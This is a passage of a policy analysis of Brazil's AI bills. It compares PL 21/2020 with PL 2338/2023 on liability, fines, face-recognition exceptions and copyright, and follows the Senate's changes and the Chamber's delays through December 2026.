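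High-risk systems would need an algorithmic impact assessment by a team with the technical, scientific and legal knowledge and the independence to do the work. The conclusions would be public, apart from trade secrets. Public bodies would also have to hold a consultation and a hearing before using a high-risk system.

**Liability.** The jurists' bill would make suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. For other systems it would presume fault, so the company would have to show that it had not been negligent. Someone whom police arrested after a false face match could sue the software company without proving a mistake in its code. But each company would be liable only "to the extent of its participation" in the harm, which kept part of the cap in PL 21/2020. Consumers would be better protected because their claims would stay under the consumer code, which imposes joint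 liability. The customer in the earlier shop-camera example could again expect to collect the whole R$30,000 from the shop.

Under the jurists' draft, the federal executive would designate an authority to coordinate with the sector regulators. This authority could suspend an AI system or fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement. The LGPD has the same limits on fines.

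| Contested point | PL 21/2020, as passed by the Chamber | PL 2338/2023, as filed | Campaign's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | None of its own | Fines and suspension | Met |
| Liability | Fault-based unless another law provides otherwise | Strict for high risk, presumed fault for the rest | Met |
| Explanation | General criteria, where risk is relevant | Right to an explanation of the decision | Met |
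| Human review | No right | Right for significant decisions, unless proven impossible | Largely met |
| Discrimination | "Mitigate the possibility" of discriminatory use | Ban on discriminatory systems, but no explicit antiracist standard | Partly met |
| Impact assessment | Not required | Required for high risk, with public conclusions | Partly met |
| Social scoring | No rule | Banned for public authorities only | Partly met |
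| Police facial recognition in public | No rule | Allowed under a specific law and a court order | Ban refused |
| Predictive policing | No rule | High-risk, with safeguards | Ban refused |
| Emotion recognition | No rule | People must be told | Ban refused |
| Autonomous weapons | No rule | No rule | Ban refused |
| Training on protected works | Open to anyone, within limits | Research bodies, journalism, museums, archives and libraries | Partly met |

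The campaign therefore got most of what it had asked for on enforcement and individual rights, but much less on prohibitions. The copyright exception, the one point on which it clearly agreed with industry, was narrower than in the Chamber's bill because commercial developers no longer qualified.

### Did the jurists copy Europe?

Pedro Ramos, a technology lawyer who sat on IAB Brasil's advisory council, made the fullest case against the new bill in *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, a 2023 RedeGN article. Ramos thought PL 21/2020 was too vague and considered PL 2338/2023 the most complete of the four Senate bills he compared. But he argued that the jurists had gone from one extreme to the other. Their bill closely followed the European Union's AI Act, which was not yet law, so Brazil would be testing rules whose effects nobody knew.

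The jurists' bill clearly resembles the European proposal of 2021 in its risk categories and banned uses. This was partly what the campaign had wanted, since IRIS had held up the European proposal as a model for both definitions and prohibitions. The bill's chapter on individual rights built on the LGPD and the consumer code, whereas the European proposal was mainly a product-safety law and gave affected people few rights of their own. The bill also put liability in the same law, which the European proposal did not. *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) reports that the jurists also relied on recommendations from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as PL 21/2020 had done.

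Before Ramos wrote, Bioni had defended the report at the commission's last meeting, saying that it put the global North and South on an equal footing. The seminar's list of speakers does not support this claim. García and Venturini counted 26 speakers, 13 from the United States, 11 from Europe, one from elsewhere in Latin America, one from Africa and none from Asia. Ramos had good reason to ask the Senate to hear from countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria.

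He argued that detailed duties and large fines could strengthen the biggest firms, which can best afford lawyers and compliance staff. Bioni replied in the Senate that protecting rights and encouraging innovation need not conflict, because companies also benefit from predictable rules. The bill provided for regulatory sandboxes and kept its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Still, a three-person company that sold software for screening job applicants would have faced the same impact assessment as a multinational, and predictable rules would not have covered the cost.

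The fines were less of a threat to small firms than Ramos suggested. A company with revenue of R$5 million could be fined at most R$100,000 per infringement. Only companies with revenue of at least R$2.5 billion could be fined the maximum of R$50 million. Above that revenue, the maximum fine shrank as a share of revenue, to 0.2% for a group earning R$25 billion in Brazil.

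## What has happened to the replacement bill since 2023?

Pacheco's bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it as of 5 December 2026. The groups that had fought PL 21/2020 defended its replacement during this period, while still objecting to parts of it.

The Coalition, which had campaigned against PL 21/2020, published a letter supporting the replacement bill on 14 June 2023, about six weeks after Pacheco filed it. *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, a case study by the global civil-society alliance CIVICUS, lists that letter alongside an April petition for participatory regulation, submissions to lawmakers and direct meetings with members of Congress.

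### Gomes's committee

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA, to examine the bills related to the jurists' report, according to a later report by the committee's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes. Gomes is a senator from Tocantins and a member of the right-wing Liberal Party, so the campaigners now depended on a politician who was not an obvious ally.

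Gomes presented a first draft on 24 April 2024 and revised it repeatedly until December. Senators proposed almost 200 amendments, and he accepted 49 of them in full or in part, according to *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*, an article by the business news service BNamericas.

The committee approved his text on 5 December, after a deal between the parties, by a symbolic vote, which records no individual votes. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill then went to the floor under urgency, and the Senate passed it on 10 December. Senators were still filing amendments that day. The Senate's official history of the bill (Senado Federal) lists amendments numbered up to at least 244 and shows that the Liberal Party's leadership requested a separate vote on one of them.

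The same vote ended PL 21/2020. Gomes had recommended that the Senate declare it and six other bills *prejudicados*, according to the Senado Federal minutes of 28 November. A bill is *prejudicado* when the house has already settled its subject through another bill. The Chamber's text therefore lapsed without a Senate vote on its merits, three years after 413 deputies supported it.

The campaigners had complained in 2021 that PL 21/2020 was being rushed, and the new bill also reached the floor under urgency, with a committee text only days old. But this time Gomes had put successive drafts before the public for more than seven months, and a committee had voted on the final one.

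### What the Senate changed

The Senate dropped the jurists' two main liability rules, which were strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. The approved text leaves consumer claims to the consumer code and other claims to the Civil Code and special statutes. Courts must consider a system's autonomy and risk when deciding which kind of liability applies. They must also reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the system's workings make proof excessively hard.

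The change matters most to people who are not consumers. Someone who sued the software company after a false face match led to their arrest would again have to argue that article 927 of the Civil Code applies, or ask the judge to make the company prove that it took care. This protects victims less than the 2023 draft did, but more than PL 21/2020, which did not help them prove fault.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024), Zanatta and Rielli of Data Privacy Brasil write that the liability rules "were also maintained" between the committee's November and December 2024 versions. This does not mean that the jurists' rules survived.

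The best-known removal from the bill's list of high-risk uses was the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. The jurists had not listed them, but Gomes added them during 2024 and took them out before the committee vote. CIVICUS attributes the removal to pressure from technology companies, which, together with opposition politicians, equated the bill's references to "information integrity" with censorship.

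Gomes also deleted risks to information integrity, free expression and the democratic process from the criteria for classifying new uses as high-risk. A new article 77 leaves to a separate law any regulation of online content that may affect free expression, including AI used for moderation and recommendation. Developers of generative AI would no longer have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to rights before selling a system.

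The censorship argument was stronger against some of these provisions than others. A high-risk label would mainly have required platforms to assess and document what their algorithms did, and would not have required them to remove particular posts. An open-ended power to act against threats to "information integrity" could more easily have been used to control speech.

A less noticed omission is credit scoring. The jurists had named it as a high-risk use, but it does not appear in Zanatta and Rielli's list. The Senate also restricted three rights to people affected by high-risk systems: the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review. A rejected loan applicant would therefore have those rights under the new law only if regulators treated the loan as an essential service or added credit scoring to the list. Otherwise the applicant would have only the LGPD's weaker right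 to a review.

The Senate also narrowed the requirement for a preliminary risk assessment. The jurists had required one from every supplier, but the final text requires it only for general-purpose and generative systems and makes it voluntary for the rest. A company selling a tool that ranks job applicants would still have to meet the high-risk duties, but it would not have to do the assessment meant to show whether those duties apply.

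**Police face recognition.** The approved bill bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces and then makes four exceptions:

- Police may use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's prior authorisation, if there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other way to get the proof, and the offence is not minor.
- They may use it to find victims or missing people, or to meet a serious and imminent threat to life or safety.
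- They may use it during a crime in progress that carries more than two years in prison, if they notify a judge immediately.
- They may use it to recapture fugitives, carry out arrest warrants and enforce restrictions that a court has ordered.

The Senate's text drops the jurists' requirement for a further federal law, so police could use the exceptions as soon as the bill took effect. The last exception is especially broad. The Senate's text would allow police to scan a crowd for people with outstanding warrants, the use behind the wrongful-arrest example in the 2022 criticism of PL 21/2020, although a public authority would have to review the software's match.

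The groups consistently contested this. In May 2024 the Coalition made a joint submission on Gomes's first draft with several criminal-justice organisations and Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights"), a campaign to ban face recognition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024). Data Privacy Brasil also opposed remote face recognition throughout 2024.

The campaigners did better on other prohibitions in the Senate than they had with the jurists. The Senate banned autonomous weapons, which the 2023 draft did not cover, and systems that use people's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime. However, the high-risk list still includes software that searches large data sets for criminal patterns and behavioural profiles, or that authorities use to predict violations from individual profiles. Police could plausibly describe a banned product in those terms,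 so the value of the ban would depend on regulators and judges. Emotion recognition, previously subject to a duty to inform people, is now on the high-risk list, but the Coalition wanted it banned.

On copyright, the 2023 draft had only a narrow exception for research and similar uses. The Senate added obligations for everyone else. Developers must publish a summary of the protected works they have used, and the owners may forbid their use. AI companies must pay owners who live in Brazil for works used in training, at rates that take the company's size into account, and owners may negotiate collectively. Scientific and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries are exempt if they obtained the works lawfully, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need.

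The Senate named the data protection agency, the ANPD, as coordinator of a national system, the SIA, rather than leaving the government to choose the authority. Within the SIA, existing regulators such as the central bank and the telecoms and health agencies would apply the law in their own sectors. Business had pressed for this sectoral arrangement, and Data Privacy Brasil had long argued that a general law could accommodate it.

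### New allies and their price

The campaign's most famous supporters joined over copyright. The singer Marisa Monte called for clear rules, and the musicians Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and Milton Nascimento and the actor Fernanda Torres signed a letter to the senators. More than 600 creators and cultural organisations backed the bill, BNamericas reported. Over 35,000 people registered support on the Senate's e-Cidadania website, according to Zanatta and Rielli. That is a respectable number for a technical bill, but it does not measure public opinion because visitors to the site are self-selected.

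The alliance also led the campaign to reverse its position on copyright. The Coalition had defended the Chamber's broad copyright exception, but by late 2024 it was warning senators against amendments that would delete the artists' protections. Zanatta and Rielli counted the copyright section among civil society's main victories. The research exemption would still cover the immunologist in the Coalition's earlier example if she worked at a university, but a start-up that wanted to sell the same diagnostic system would have to pay.

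Workers fared worse than artists. The union confederation CUT and Fenadados, a federation of data-processing workers, wanted employment safeguards, but the national industry confederation CNI and its São Paulo counterpart FIESP opposed them. At CNI's request, Gomes removed the rules on mass layoffs and the workers' right to take part in impact assessments. He left only an instruction to regulators and the labour ministry to write guidelines on matters such as training and collective bargaining.

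Data Privacy Brasil objected publicly to this dilution in November, yet after the committee vote it called on the Senate and then the Chamber to pass the bill without setbacks. When Gomes presented the final text, he cited the support of the Coalition, FIESP, Febraban and a confederation of health providers. But Idec, a consumer-defence organisation, said the final version "drastically reduces" the safeguards, criticised the voluntary risk assessment, and complained that each new draft removed rights while gaining support from large technology companies.

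Idec's complaint fairly describes the direction of the last drafts, but comparing the bill with PL 21/2020 supports those who accepted the compromise. The Senate's bill still had bans, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, a supervisor and penalties, and Brazil would have had none of these if the bill had been defeated.

### Industry and the case for lighter rules

Business groups were divided. Febraban called the text an "adequate and viable alternative". ABES signed an open letter with 13 other associations saying that the bill could make commercial AI training unfeasible in Brazil. It objected to paying for content and disclosing data sets, and called the bill more restrictive than the European Union's AI Act.

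ABES had a good argument on copyright, because the European law requires a summary of training material but does not itself oblige developers to pay for it. In 2021 ABES had said that Brazil needed no new sanctions or authority, but three years later it proposed instead that the law's binding rules cover only high-risk systems, prohibited systems and general-purpose models.

Some senators wanted further cuts. Marcos Rogério, from Gomes's party, proposed removing the copyright section, arguing that the subject needed more analysis. He also proposed removing the remaining worker provisions, which he said would create bureaucracy and hinder adoption. Gomes rejected both amendments.

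The lobbying continued after the Senate vote. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor, told CIVICUS that Microsoft, industry associations and agribusiness were among those seeking to weaken the bill. She also said that campaigners were at a practical disadvantage because most of their organisations are in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro or the north-east, and repeated trips to Brasília cost them money that companies can easily spare.

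### The Chamber since 2025

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, the former rapporteur of PL 21/2020. The committee's rapporteur was Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba in the centre-right Progressistas party. The committee's schedule, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), provided for balanced panels, followed by a report, a debate and a committee vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, a much fuller process than the one Canziani had overseen four years earlier.

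In August 2025 the Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent the committee a briefing on the bill's list of rights and called the list's existence non-negotiable. It asked that people affected by any AI system also be entitled to learn about the system's capabilities and limits, refuse the use of their data for training, and obtain human review whatever the level of risk. It also wanted the rights reserved for high-risk systems to apply to any system that had caused harm or demonstrably threatened to. This change would help a rejected loan applicant if the bank's software proved harmful, even though credit scoring is no longer on the list of high-risk systems.

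The briefing's hardest demand is to keep a high-risk system off the market if human oversight is provably impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The Senate would excuse such a system from oversight if the operator found an effective alternative. The Coalition's ban is reasonable for software that decides who receives a welfare benefit. It is harder to apply to software that balances an electricity network in fractions of a second, unless a person's power to monitor and stop the system counts as oversight. The briefing is also inconsistent about technical limits, because it proposes deleting a clause that ties rights to the "state of the art" but includes the same qualification in its own new right to human review.

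On 10 December 2025 the Coalition, worried that it had not seen Ribeiro's report, asked him to release it and allow time to study any changes to the Senate's version. *Open letter* (2025), published by Coalition member Transparência Brasil, reproduces the request. The government had meanwhile prepared a companion bill to create the SIA. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to consider this bill alongside the main one.

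On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. He said that Ribeiro's report was unfinished, that other business was blocking the agenda and that the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate, which has the final say on the bill (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July Congress put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies still had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI during the campaign.

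Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it by 1 October 2026. Ribeiro can draw on any of them. In June he had declined to add incentives for data centres to the AI bill, and asked the Chamber to give priority to a separate bill on them, as Sobreira (2026) reports in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*.

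As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign that Ribeiro had published his text, so nobody outside the negotiations could say whether it would bring back any part of PL 21/2020. His speeches give limited clues. PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reported that he argued for a "living law" in June. *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (Borges, 2026) reported that on 11 November he said ordinary legislation could not keep up with the technology and called for flexible rules that could be updated often. He also said that people must not delegate their responsibilities to machines, and mentioned the risk of companies losing control of their systems.

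Supporters of PL 21/2020 made the same point about slow legislation, but Ribeiro can make it without adopting their solution. A law can impose firm duties and let regulators update the details, as the Senate's version does with its high-risk list. The campaigners would have more reason to worry if his report left the duties themselves to later regulation or restored the preference for fault-based liability.

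Despite the elections, the Chamber passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets in early December. Motta stressed that the text barred any interference in content moderation or free expression, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The AI bill can remain pending after the new legislature begins in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills from the Senate when the legislature changes.
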